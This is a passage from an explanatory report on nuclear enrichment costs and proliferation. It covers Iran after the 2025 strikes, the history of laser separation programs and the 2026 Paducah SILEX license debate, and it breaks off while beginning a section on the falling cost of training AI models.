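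Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025. Zimmt believes Iran has people who could replace some of them, though probably with less experience. The loss was mainly in weapon design, however, and Zimmt describes Iran's knowledge of centrifuge manufacturing as intact. The need to build up tacit knowledge had made the program slow to start, but that knowledge was now one of the hardest parts of it to destroy. Thousands of people had worked on the program over several decades, according to Bunn, who concludes that their expertise "cannot be fully bombed away".

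### What inspectors no longer know

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors went to Natanz and Fordow regularly and would have noticed any attempt to enrich to weapons grade. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites since. A law that took effect in July 2025 made cooperation depend on security guarantees for Iran's sites and scientists. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in September on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void after UN sanctions came back into force at the end of the month.

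The 2026 memorandum briefly seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. In June Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said this could happen only after a final agreement, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Grossi asked again for immediate access in October, at a UN Security Council meeting covered in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

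In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that Iran refused to discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack it. The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but inspectors had not checked Iran's for 17 months. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

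The IAEA singled out the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had told the agency about on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex, but the IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contains nuclear material.

As of December 7, there were still no IAEA inspectors in Iran and the country's leader had not authorized talks, according to its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, as reported in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. Eslami also said that Iranian expertise would make it possible to rebuild the damaged sites. He has a motive to say so, but Zimmt and Bunn, who do not, also think much of the expertise has survived.

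### Was Iran stopped, or did it stop itself?

People who fear cheap enrichment can cite the missing plant at Isfahan, the uncounted centrifuges and the engineers who know how to make more. The bombing destroyed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but it ended the inspections that tracked its uranium. Other governments now have to worry about a much smaller plant they might not find.

The Isfahan plant is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Iran declared it and the IAEA lost its chance to inspect it when the war began. Iran's two earlier secret plants were both exposed before they had enriched any uranium, Natanz by an exile group in 2002 and Fordow by Western governments in 2009. That is a better record than Cameron's pessimistic 1961 study would suggest, though it leaves out any plant that nobody has found. Even a small plant can be discovered through the people and parts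 it needs, and the 2025 strikes showed how much Israeli intelligence knew about the program.

More optimistically, Iran began with foreign designs in 1987 and still had no known bomb almost four decades later. Technical difficulty explains much of the delay in the first 19 years. It explains much less after about 2013, when Iran could already have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two or three months. By 2025 it explains almost nothing, and the main obstacle was that Khamenei had not given the order to build a bomb.

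Zimmt attributes Khamenei's restraint to fear of a war with Israel and the United States. Khamenei also believed that being close to a bomb would deter those countries without the risks of building one. If so, outside pressure worked more by influencing his decision than by keeping the technology out of reach. American intelligence and the IAEA believe Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. If that was when the government gave up, Iran would count under Hymans's method as a failed project of 18 years, followed by two decades of a different policy. The failed project supports Hymans's view that weapons projects often go badly, but the next two decades provide little evidence about it, because Iran was steadily improving its enrichment without trying to finish a bomb.

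Fear of an attack is a weaker reason for restraint now that Iran has been attacked twice. In September 2025, 71 members of Iran's parliament called for nuclear weapons, and the former defense minister Ali Shamkhani said the next month that he wished he had pursued them in the 1990s. Bunn expects the 2026 war to leave a government more determined to get a bomb. Zimmt agrees that the motive has grown, but thinks trying to build one would still be dangerous for Iran's leaders, because foreign intelligence might discover the attempt and they could lose power in the war that followed. Iran's leaders could reverse Khamenei's policy much faster than their engineers could rebuild Natanz, and they would not have to wait for Natanz if they can still reach the uranium already enriched to 60%.

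## Laser separation from the 1970s to the 2000s: a cost reduction that did not arrive

From the 1970s on, laboratories in the United States, France and Japan worked on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, hoping to make enrichment cheaper than it was with centrifuges. In 1985, American officials expected the method to cut the cost of enrichment by about two-thirds, but none of these programs led to a commercial plant. During the same period, scientists in South Korea and Iran used lasers to enrich tiny amounts of uranium without telling the IAEA, and the South Koreans enriched some of theirs to 77%.

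### How lasers separate isotopes

Diffusion plants and centrifuges sort molecules by weight and gain only a little at each stage. A laser can act on one isotope and leave the other almost unaffected. An atom absorbs only certain colors of light, which depend on the energy levels of its electrons. The nucleus slightly affects those levels, so uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colors. Operators can tune a laser to a color so pure that only uranium-235 absorbs it.

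In the atomic-vapor method, engineers turn uranium metal into a vapor of single atoms. Laser light knocks an electron off the uranium-235 atoms, which leaves them electrically charged, and charged plates pull them out of the vapor. In the molecular method, engineers start with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuge plants use. The light gives energy to the molecules that contain uranium-235, so a later step can separate them from the rest. The nuclear industry already knew how to handle the gas, whereas molten uranium metal is difficult and expensive to work with, but the lasers for the atomic method were easier to develop.

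With perfect selection, one pass would turn natural uranium into pure uranium-235. Real machines fell well short of that. According to Hecht's *Laser Isotope Enrichment*, a history of the field, researchers concentrated on the lasers, but in both methods the selected atoms or molecules then collided with others, which mixed the isotopes again before they could be collected.

### What $2 billion bought at Livermore

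The first people to worry about laser enrichment were its developers. Arthur Kantrowitz founded the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, an American company with an early atomic-vapor process. He recalled being frightened because "it seems like it's a garage operation". He imposed special security rules, but later decided that the process was too complex for terrorists. He said it might be "an easy way to make 1000 bombs", but not an easy way to make one. Avco's joint venture with Exxon's nuclear business spent more than $70 million and closed in 1981 after the government refused to pay for a demonstration plant.

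The AEC had started two competing projects of its own in 1972, one on atomic vapor at the Livermore laboratory in California and one on molecules at Los Alamos. Livermore reported its first enriched uranium in 1974, and a 1975 photograph shows four milligrams of it, enriched to 3%, in a test tube. By the late 1970s the two projects together cost about $100 million a year. The Department of Energy closed the Los Alamos project in 1982.

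In 1985 the department chose Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's laser process as the best candidate to replace its old diffusion plants. It calculated that lasers could produce a SWU for as little as $25, compared with $70 to $80 for diffusion. The laboratory later wrote that a commercial plant would need 84 separation units to do the work of more than 150,000 centrifuges. It would also use only 5% as much electricity as diffusion. That was a large saving for the United States, which still relied on diffusion, but centrifuges already saved about as much electricity, so to beat them a laser plant had to be cheaper to build.

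In August 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, reported that independent experts expected Livermore's demonstration to succeed. But the demonstration would not provide the cost figures needed to decide whether to build a plant. The office suggested giving the technology to a new government corporation, which would have to persuade private investors to pay for a plant. Congress did so in 1992, and the corporation, USEC, became a private company in 1998.

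Livermore completed a pilot plant in the fall of 1997 and ran it for more than a year and a half. The table compares the program's goals with its results, using figures from Livermore, Hecht and USEC (1999).

| | Goal or estimate | Position in spring 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of enrichment | $25 per SWU, a third of the cost of diffusion | About the same as diffusion |
| Running time before an overhaul | 400 hours | Reached once, in 1997. Three tests in 1998 fell well short, and one in March 1999 ran for 290 hours |
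| Efficiency of enrichment | 100% of the design target | 80% in the best tests |
| Cost of a commercial plant | $2.5 billion | More than $2.5 billion |

USEC stopped the program on June 9, 1999. It said the remaining problems would take at least another year to solve, and that even then a plant would earn too little to justify the risk. By that time the government had spent $1.8 billion over 26 years, according to Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS*, and USEC had added about $100 million. Part of the government's money had gone to a related plutonium project.

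The people who had worked on the process thought USEC had given up too early. Bruce Warner, who led the program at Livermore, insisted, "It works." Livermore blamed USEC's finances for the decision, including falling prices for enriched uranium, the rising cost of running the diffusion plants and the need to keep paying dividends. The laboratory expected to show within months that lasers could match or beat every existing technology. USEC's spokeswoman said the company was "not saying that the technology won't work."

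Livermore may have been right that the process would have improved, since engineers already had upgrades in place to recover about half of the missing efficiency. But USEC's decision looks reasonable on Livermore's own figures. After 26 years, the process had only matched the method it was meant to replace, while centrifuges had kept improving. Diluting surplus Russian weapons uranium also produced reactor fuel at well below the price of newly enriched uranium. USEC kept the patents and turned to other options, including centrifuges and SILEX, a molecular laser process from Australia.

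### France and Japan

France's state-backed atomic-vapor program, SILVA, ended for much the same reasons as Livermore's, which suggests that USEC's finances were not the whole explanation. In 2000 the French atomic energy commission and its industrial partner asked three outside experts, including a former research minister, to compare SILVA with the centrifuge. They concluded that the centrifuge was less risky, cheaper and quicker to bring into industrial use.

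AREVA's *Alternatives et solutions* accepts that SILVA had been shown to enrich uranium, but describes the remaining problems as impossible to solve under market conditions, even with the technologies and materials foreseeable over the next twenty years. AREVA, the French nuclear company, had an interest in dismissing the alternative because it was making the case for its own new centrifuge plant. But it also committed money to centrifuges, agreeing in 2003 to buy half of the Urenco subsidiary that makes them.

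In its first phase, from 1987 to 1992, Japan's laser program enriched uranium to 5%, enough for reactor fuel, but its capacity was only 12 SWU a year, according to JAEA, the country's atomic energy agency. Thirteen of Iran's basic IR-1 centrifuges could do the same work. At 12 SWU a year, the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity would take 450 years. Japan's economy ministry decided to end the program in 2001 because it doubted that the technology was practical and affordable, according to The Japan Times' *Long costly effort to enrich uranium with laser tech will now* (2001).

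### South Korea's experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in early 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), about 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorized the work. The scientists started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2% and the highest was 77%, well above the 60% that later caused alarm when Iran reached it.

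The amount was far too small for a weapon. The 200 milligrams, enriched to 10.2%, contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The scientists had shown that their lasers could pick out uranium-235, but not that they could collect much of it, since they recovered less than a thousandth of the roughly 25 grams in the 3.5 kg of natural uranium.

The small team also built on earlier work at the institute, which had been doing laser research since the mid-1960s and had received foreign help. The institute's scientists had carried out at least ten related experiments with uranium since 1993.

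The IAEA was more worried about the secrecy than about the uranium. South Korea refused inspectors' requests to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. It let them in in March 2004 but did not allow them to take samples, and it still said the laser program involved no nuclear material. It disclosed the experiments only when it had to submit its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a country must report and where inspectors can go. The IAEA's governing board called the failure to report the work a "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued.

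### Iran's four contracts

Iran tried to buy laser enrichment instead of developing it alone. Between 1975 and 1998 it signed contracts with four foreign suppliers, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The equipment from the first contract never worked properly, and the equipment from the second was incomplete.

The third supplied a laboratory in Tehran. Its target was one milligram of uranium enriched to 3% in no more than eight hours, a rate that would yield about a gram a year if the equipment ran continuously. The laboratory met the target, and its best results averaged 8% enrichment and peaked at 13%. But the equipment worked well only until 1994, when the foreign scientists finished their work and left. After that, the Iranians had constant technical problems and no further success. They seem to have lacked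 the tacit knowledge to keep the machines running, much as Libya did with its centrifuges.

Under the fourth contract, Iran set up a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad in 2002. The supplier could not get export licenses for some of the equipment, so Iran used old lasers from the Tehran laboratory instead. Iran declared that it had reached 0.8% enrichment, barely above natural uranium, and the IAEA's own measurements were consistent with that. IAEA experts judged that the complete system in the contract could have produced HEU, but according to information from Iran, the equipment that arrived could have made only grams of it. Export controls therefore made a difference, because a laser plant needs specialized parts that Iran could not easily replace.

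Iran dismantled the plant in May 2003, three months before it let inspectors visit, and admitted in October that it had been enriching uranium there. The IAEA found the evidence consistent with the enrichment levels and quantities Iran reported, but could not account exactly for material that Iran said it had thrown away.

### From milligrams to kilograms

A laboratory can reach high enrichment because it only has to collect a few atoms well, but a production plant has to process tonnes of uranium, keep the lasers stable for months and collect most of the uranium-235 before it mixes with the rest again. Livermore's pilot plant came closest to production scale. It processed several thousand kilograms of uranium, comparable to the 6,110 kg of natural uranium needed for one significant quantity. But the work took more than a year and a half, in a program that employed about 500 people at the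 end, and Hecht notes that the Livermore process was not set up to make HEU.

The enrichment level that a secret laser laboratory has reached is therefore a poor guide to how close a country is to a bomb. A laser laboratory can reach 60% or 77% in just a speck of metal on a collector plate, whereas centrifuge operators who reached those levels would usually have a working cascade and have already done most of the separative work.

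### Would a government care about the cost?

USEC, AREVA and the Japanese ministry were all judging lasers as a way to make reactor fuel, but a government that wants a bomb can accept much worse economics. The market price of enrichment in 2000 was about $80 to $85 per SWU. Even if laser enrichment had cost ten times as much, the separative work for one significant quantity would have cost less than $5 million. Such a government could also replace worn parts after every run. Oak Ridge's calutrons did the final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb even though they were very uneconomic.

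The cost of each SWU, however, would be small compared with the cost of getting the process to work. Livermore had $2 billion, some of the world's best laser scientists and no need to hide, but after 26 years it still had corrosion problems. Union Carbide's team of 15 had a centrifuge cascade running within 15 months. The French experts advising a fuel company found that centrifuges were quicker and less risky, which would matter just as much to a weapons program. The commercial failure of laser separation shows little about whether it could make a bomb's worth of uranium, but the reasons for that failure suggest that most governments would do better with centrifuges.

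A 2001 Livermore article, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, reports a similar view, that atomic-vapor separation was too difficult for a typical country of middling wealth seeking nuclear weapons. But the United States, a rich nuclear power, funded a parallel laser program in the 1980s to purify plutonium for new warheads, with a budget of $76 million in 1983 alone. Livermore demonstrated the process in the early 1990s, but the end of the Cold War, rather than market prices, removed the need for it.

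The technical obstacles may also shrink. Boureston and Ferguson, in *Separation anxiety*, called them formidable, but noted that laser plants are typically smaller than other enrichment plants, use less energy, are easier to hide and might one day be cheaper. Much of the progress could come from work unrelated to uranium. In 2004 South Korea was still developing small, powerful lasers to separate isotopes of other elements, and the IAEA observed that these could be suitable for enriching uranium too. Better industrial lasers could help laser enrichment as better machine tools helped the centrifuge, although they would not by themselves solve the problem of collecting uranium-235.

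## SILEX and the Paducah plant: laser enrichment licensed in 2026

On November 30, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a company to enrich uranium with lasers at Paducah, Kentucky. No commercial laser enrichment plant has ever operated. This one would use SILEX, the Australian process that USEC considered after it gave up on Livermore's laser process in 1999. The companies behind SILEX expect it to need less space, electricity and money than centrifuges. If they are right, a small secret plant might have the same advantages, and since 2010 a group of physicists has wanted licensing to include an assessment of that risk.

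### A classified process in private hands

SILEX stands for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. It is a molecular method, so it works on uranium hexafluoride gas instead of the metal vapor used in Livermore's process. Laser light acts slightly more on the molecules that contain uranium-235 and changes how they behave in a stream of gas. Equipment then draws off the richer part of the gas, and operators repeat the step until they reach the desired enrichment.

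Silex Systems, the Australian company that invented the process, licenses it exclusively to Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), a North Carolina company that General Electric and Hitachi used to run. Silex now owns 51% of GLE, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco owns 49%, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco in offtake agreement for US laser enrichment plant* (2026). Cameco has agreed to buy everything the Paducah plant produces.

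SILEX came to the United States under a 1999 agreement with Australia. In June 2001 the secretary of energy classified it under the Atomic Energy Act. According to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, the government had never before used the act to classify information that belonged entirely to a private company. The public record of the decision is five sentences long, according to CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an article critical of the plant. Silex withholds details such as the laser settings and the shape of the separating equipment, according to *SILEX*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Outsiders therefore know roughly what SILEX does but can't easily check its performance.

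### From Wilmington to Paducah

In 2012 the NRC licensed an earlier GLE laser plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, with a capacity of 6 million SWU a year and an enrichment limit of 8%. GLE never built it because of poor market conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence*. The Fukushima accident had happened in 2011, and demand for reactor fuel was weak.

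Old waste at Paducah revived the project. A gaseous diffusion plant ran there from 1952 to 2013, and its operators often found it easier to use a lot of uranium than to extract the uranium-235 thoroughly. According to Wald's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?*, some of the tails they left behind still contain 0.3 to 0.4% uranium-235, about half the natural level. In 2016 the Department of Energy agreed to sell GLE about 200,000 tonnes of tails, at a price that is still secret.

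In 2025 GLE completed a large-scale demonstration at a test site in Wilmington. The company said it had reached level 6 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, which generally means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. It is now working on level 7. CSIS calls the demonstration industrial-scale but notes that independent verification of GLE's claims is limited. Livermore's process also ran in a large pilot plant but never became commercial.

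GLE completed its application for the Paducah license in June 2025. The NRC accepted the application that August and took 16 months to review it, about half as long as its earlier reviews of enrichment plants. In October 2026, Silex's chief executive still expected the license in early 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026).

The table's license terms come from World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), and its cost and schedule come from Mercer's *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (2026).

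| | Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility |
|---|---|
| Maximum capacity | 6 million SWU a year |
| Maximum output of natural-grade uranium from tails | 2,000 tonnes a year |
| Enrichment limit | 5% for ordinary reactor fuel, 8% for a newer grade called LEU+ |
| Estimated cost | $1.76 billion |
| Planned start of construction | 2027 |
| Planned start of production | 2030 |
| Final investment decision | Not yet made |

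The plant would raise the tails to the natural level of 0.7% uranium-235 and enrich natural uranium into reactor fuel. GLE expects to get about 70,000 tonnes of natural-grade material from the tails over the plant's lifetime. If the tails average 0.35% uranium-235, the separative-work formula implies that the new waste would contain about 0.16%, and that producing 2,000 tonnes a year would take roughly 1.6 million SWU. Most of the plant's capacity would therefore be available to make fuel.

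At full size, the Paducah plant would have about a tenth of the world's 2022 enrichment capacity. A weapons program would need less than a thousandth of Paducah's capacity to make one significant quantity a year. The license forbids enrichment above 8%, and the plant would be under American guard, so critics worry mainly about small copies in other countries.

The license allows GLE to build the plant but does not require it to. GLE has started preparing the site, but its owners have not yet committed the money. The Wilmington plant was also licensed but never built.

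### Snyder's model of a small weapons plant

In *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016), the physicist Ryan Snyder used published science to model a laser process that SILEX may use, though he could not confirm that it does. He designed a hypothetical cascade that would enrich natural uranium to 90%, which is weapons grade, and estimated the space, electricity and skills it would require.

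Snyder (2021), in *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, described a laser plant that would produce 32.5 kg a year of uranium enriched to 90%, slightly more than one significant quantity. He estimated that it would occupy 300 square meters and use less than 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, compared with 50 for Urenco's centrifuges. He put the total work at 9,000 SWU, more than the 5,400 SWU in the earlier example, probably because his cascade would leave less uranium-235 in the waste.

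These figures are less alarming next to those for a good centrifuge plant. Snyder's plant would do about 30 SWU per square meter a year, almost exactly what a modern centrifuge plant does. Snyder seems to have known this, since he listed "smaller space required than most centrifuge designs" as an attraction for weapons production but added Urenco's name with a question mark. The electricity saving is proportionally larger, since his plant would draw a steady 10 kilowatts and a Urenco-style plant about 51, but an intelligence service would struggle to notice either.

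The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes the difference look greater in *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. It compares Snyder's plant, which would be smaller than a basketball court, with commercial centrifuge plants, which often exceed tens of thousands of square meters. But a commercial plant does hundreds of times as much enrichment, and a centrifuge plant built to make one bomb a year would also fit in a small building.

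It may be fairer to compare a laser plant with the centrifuges a new program could build. Iran's IR-1 produces about 0.9 SWU a year, so matching Snyder's plant would take 10,000 of them. A laser plant could save a country with a new program a lot of space and machinery, if the country could make the lasers work.

Snyder and GLE disagree about how hard that would be. Snyder suggested in his assessment that the necessary skills might be less demanding than those for centrifuges, and he later noted that laser expertise is more widely available. He thought the hardest part would probably be handling the gas between stages and collecting the enriched product. According to an expert who was allowed to read GLE's internal study, it found that the greatest barrier to the spread of SILEX was that it is much more difficult than centrifuge enrichment.

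Unlike Snyder, GLE knew the real process, but it also had an interest in its answer. The failed programs in the United States, France and Japan support GLE's answer. So does GLE's own lack of a commercial plant, though the company dates from 2007 and the weak market accounts for some of the delay. But the process could become easier once somebody has a working design, as the centrifuge did after Zippe took his design to Virginia.

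Snyder's numbers could be wrong in either direction. His space and energy estimates assume a separation factor of about 2, while Silex claims 2 to 20, and a higher factor would make the plant smaller and more efficient. On the other hand, the energy figure comes from a hypothetical design with favorable assumptions, and nobody has published a test of a complete cascade. *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016), an editorial in Science & Global Security, the journal that published his paper, called the assessment preliminary and said it showed the need for a formal public assessment by people with access to the actual design. In 2021, Snyder described the paper as "fairly limited".

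### What the companies claim

In 2006 a Silex executive said the process might be 1.6 to 16 times as efficient as first-generation centrifuges. This range probably compares separation factors, because dividing the claimed SILEX factors of 2 and 20 by a typical centrifuge's factor of about 1.25 gives exactly 1.6 and 16. If so, the figure describes how much one pass separates, which by itself does not determine how much a SWU costs. People often repeat it as if it meant that enrichment would be cheaper or use less energy.

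A high separation factor reduces the number of stages. Enriching natural uranium to 90% would take about 10 stages with a factor of 2, compared with 18 to 39 for typical centrifuges. But stages can differ greatly in price, and Livermore's process also promised excellent separation in very few steps.

| | Company claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor | 2 to 20 | No published measurement of SILEX |
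| Floor area | 75% smaller than a centrifuge plant | About the same as a modern centrifuge plant in Snyder's model |
| Electricity | Substantially less than centrifuges | A fifth as much or less in Snyder's model, with favorable assumptions |
| Cost | Comparable to the best uranium mines for material made from tails | No published operating costs |

The electricity saving would hardly affect the price of reactor fuel. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a modern centrifuge plant spends about $4 on electricity for each SWU, which now sells for about $180, so a process that used no electricity would save only about 2% of that price. Replacing diffusion with centrifuges saved an enormous amount of electricity, but a saving that large can't happen again.

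Any large saving would have to come from building and running the plant. Mercer divides the estimated $1.76 billion building cost by the plant's capacity and gets about $293 per SWU of annual capacity. He adds that at $180 per SWU, the plant's revenue would match the building cost in about 1.6 years. His calculation leaves out operating costs and assumes that GLE could sell all the enrichment it is licensed to do. The building estimate is also for a type of plant nobody has built. Wald, who supports the project, calls laser enrichment commercially unproven and says the price of a first plant is unclear.

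Silex's claim about mines comes from its own preliminary analysis, described in *Global Laser Enrichment*. The claim also depends on the tails that GLE would use as feed. Someone else has already mined this uranium and converted it to gas, and the government had treated it largely as waste. If Paducah makes money, cheap feed could be part of the reason, so its profits would be weak evidence that lasers enrich uranium more cheaply than centrifuges do.

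### Sixty-six cents a month

In 2010 the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen argued that laser enrichment was not worth the risk. Fuel made up about 10% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and enrichment made up about half of that, or $1.8 billion a year across the United States. They calculated that if lasers halved the cost of enrichment and the companies passed on all the savings, the average household would save 66 cents a month.

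They then made assumptions more favorable to SILEX. Doubling nuclear power would bring the saving to $1.32, and a higher uranium price, which makes enrichment more valuable, would add another 53 cents. But Silex itself expected to win at most a quarter of the market within 15 years, which reduced the total to about 45 cents.

The first calculation holds up well with current numbers. American reactor operators bought 12.7 million SWU in 2025, so halving a price of $180 would save about $1.1 billion a year, or roughly 70 cents a month for each of some 133 million households. The total is a substantial benefit, even though dividing it among so many households makes it look trivial. The calculation also leaves out the value of a secure fuel supply, which later became the main argument for the plant.

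Slakey and Cohen argued, without putting a number on the risk, that a very small plant with low power needs could be impossible to find, and that every earlier enrichment technology had spread despite efforts to keep it secret. They also answered the objection that someone else would develop laser enrichment if the United States did not. They replied that countries seeking weapons usually wait until industry has proved a technology, so delay was useful in itself. Iraq's choice of the long-established electromagnetic method fits that view. South Korea and Iran experimented with lasers before anyone had a commercial plant, but neither enriched more than tiny quantities of uranium.

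Cohen also saw a danger in countries that did not want a bomb. She told The National Interest that cheap enrichment might persuade them to make their own fuel, and that a country that already had an enrichment plant would find it easier to build a weapon later.

### Who should assess the risk?

In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, petitioned the NRC to require an assessment of proliferation risks in every application for an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel. Nearly 2,400 people wrote in support of the petition, according to APS (2013).

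The NRC refused in 2013. It gave its reasons in NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013):

- A company has no access to the intelligence needed for a useful assessment.
- The president and Congress set nonproliferation policy, and the State Department leads in carrying it out, so a domestic licensing case is the wrong place to decide it.
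- Existing rules already require plants to protect classified technology and prevent the theft or diversion of nuclear material.
- The government had already assessed SILEX before it signed the 1999 agreement with Australia.

The first reason has merit, because a fuel company is poorly placed to judge what a foreign government might do and would be assessing its own product. But the petition also suggested that NRC staff could review the assessment with other federal agencies, which would have addressed part of that problem.

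The other reasons do not fully address the risk that a profitable laser plant would lead foreign governments to develop their own. Guards and secrecy rules can only keep people from stealing a design. The 1999 assessment was part of an agreement to share the technology, and the law requires such assessments mainly to judge whether the agreement's safeguards and controls are adequate. It also came well before GLE existed or anyone had demonstrated SILEX on a large scale. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said after the refusal that nobody in the government was doing a thorough analysis. He added that he was not necessarily against the technology and that an analysis might well favor it.

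GLE's internal study was seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies, and Acton called it "insulting". The NRC said it had not considered the study when it reviewed the Wilmington plant.

The commissioners told their staff to check periodically that the rules could cope with new proliferation challenges from unfamiliar technologies, according to Bavol (2013), in *Staff Requirements*. But the application requirements for Paducah did not include an assessment of how the plant might affect the spread of weapons. Global Laser Enrichment (2026) listed the seven parts of its application in a legal filing, and none is such an assessment. They cover matters such as physical security, accounting for nuclear material and emergency planning. The NRC did have to find that the license would not be "inimical to the common defense and security", but it interprets that test as covering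 the plant itself.

Other agencies may have assessed the wider risk in secret. CSIS was still calling for a comprehensive public assessment in 2026, which suggests that none was available. Snyder says the 1999 agreement with Australia expires in 2029, a year before the plant is due to start. A new agreement would probably require a new assessment.

Local opponents of the Paducah plant focused on other issues. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, questioned the government's authority to sell the tails and the quality of the environmental review. A court dismissed a challenge by the council and several residents, according to Focal News' *Federal Regulators Approve First New U.S. Uranium Enrichment Plant in 15 Years* (2026).

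### The case for going ahead

Supporters have a better argument now than they had in 2010. Russia supplied 3.3 million of the 12.7 million SWU that American reactor operators bought in 2025, while American plants supplied only 2.9 million. The waivers that still allow Russian imports end on January 1, 2028. At full output Paducah could supply 47% of what the operators bought in 2025, and Mercer estimates that this would raise the domestic share from 23% to about 70%. But production is not due to start until two years after the waivers end.

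This is a good reason to build enrichment plants, but they don't have to use lasers. The Department of Energy has awarded billions of dollars to projects by three other companies, and up to $28.5 million to GLE. One of the three, Orano, has applied to build a centrifuge plant in Tennessee. If the government thought lasers were essential to fuel security, it would probably have given GLE a larger share.

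Re-using the tails would recover uranium without new mining and modestly reduce the waste the government has to bury. CSIS says centrifuges can't do this economically, but Wald notes that Russian and European companies with spare centrifuges have routinely extracted more uranium-235 from their feed, leaving 0.2% or less in the waste. Centrifuges could therefore do the work, and GLE has not published the costs that would show whether lasers would do it more cheaply.

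Supporters also argue that the United States could not suppress the technology by refusing to use it. More than 20 countries had tried laser enrichment by 2010, according to Slakey and Cohen. A South African company, ASP Isotopes, is developing a laser process, and researchers study related methods for making medical isotopes. Snyder agrees that relevant research now goes on in many places, but he thinks commercial success would add to the risk by encouraging more research and moving people, knowledge and equipment through channels that are hard to monitor.

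Refusing the license would therefore have caused a delay of perhaps a few years, much as the 1960 secrecy agreement on centrifuges did. That agreement did little harm because diffusion plants were already producing plenty of fuel. A refusal in 2026 would have removed a possible source of fuel when the country had too few, although other companies could have supplied some of that fuel with centrifuges.

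### Proposals for controlling laser enrichment

NTI and CSIS both want tighter export controls on specialized laser equipment, but neither asks the government to stop SILEX. NTI also wants countries to declare more of their laser work to the IAEA. CSIS proposes that the IAEA develop better ways to detect laser enrichment and train inspectors to recognize it. CSIS also asks companies to share their designs with inspectors early and allow frequent visits.

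Export controls have worked against laser enrichment before, when they kept Iran from getting some of the equipment for its pilot plant. But factories, hospitals and laboratories now use powerful lasers for many other purposes, so a suspicious order is harder to recognize. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist, was more optimistic in 2013 because he thought much of the equipment for SILEX would have to be custom-made, so an order for it would stand out. He also noted that American rules already cover unlisted goods if the exporter has reason to suspect a weapons program.

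Wider declarations can help, since one of them revealed South Korea's secret experiments. They would help less against a government willing to lie. To catch such a government, the IAEA would need inspectors who can recognize a laser plant, and the agency has described its experience as "very limited" because no declared laser enrichment plant was operating under its safeguards.

Paducah could give inspectors that experience. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, the United States chooses which of its civilian plants to open to the IAEA, and in 2013 its list excluded the areas where GLE was developing and testing SILEX. Opening Paducah would show foreign inspectors parts of a classified process, so the government would have to decide how much they could see. It could make that decision with GLE before construction begins, while the company can still change the layout to let inspectors take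 measurements without seeing the most sensitive equipment.

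## AI models: the falling cost of a fixed level of capability

Enrichment became cheaper in a few large steps, when engineers replaced one kind of machine with another. The cost of producing an AI model with a given ability falls more continuously, as developers find better methods and chipmakers sell better chips. To measure the fall, researchers choose a test score and work out what it costs to reach it in different years.

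Most of this research concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. The cost of a training run is then

cost = operations needed × price per operation

Better algorithms and better training data reduce the first term, and better chips reduce the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute.

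Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run today. If the operations needed for the same result halve every 8 months, and the price of an operation halves every 30 months, the cost after t months is

$100 million × 2^(−t/8) × 2^(−t/30)

After four years, the number of operations has halved six times, making it 64 times smaller, and each operation is about three times cheaper. The same result therefore costs 194 times less, or about $515,000. Better algorithms account for most of this 194-fold reduction, since better chips alone would have brought the cost down only to $33 million. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed halving time of 8 months, and researchers disagree widely about that number.

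### Estimates from published models

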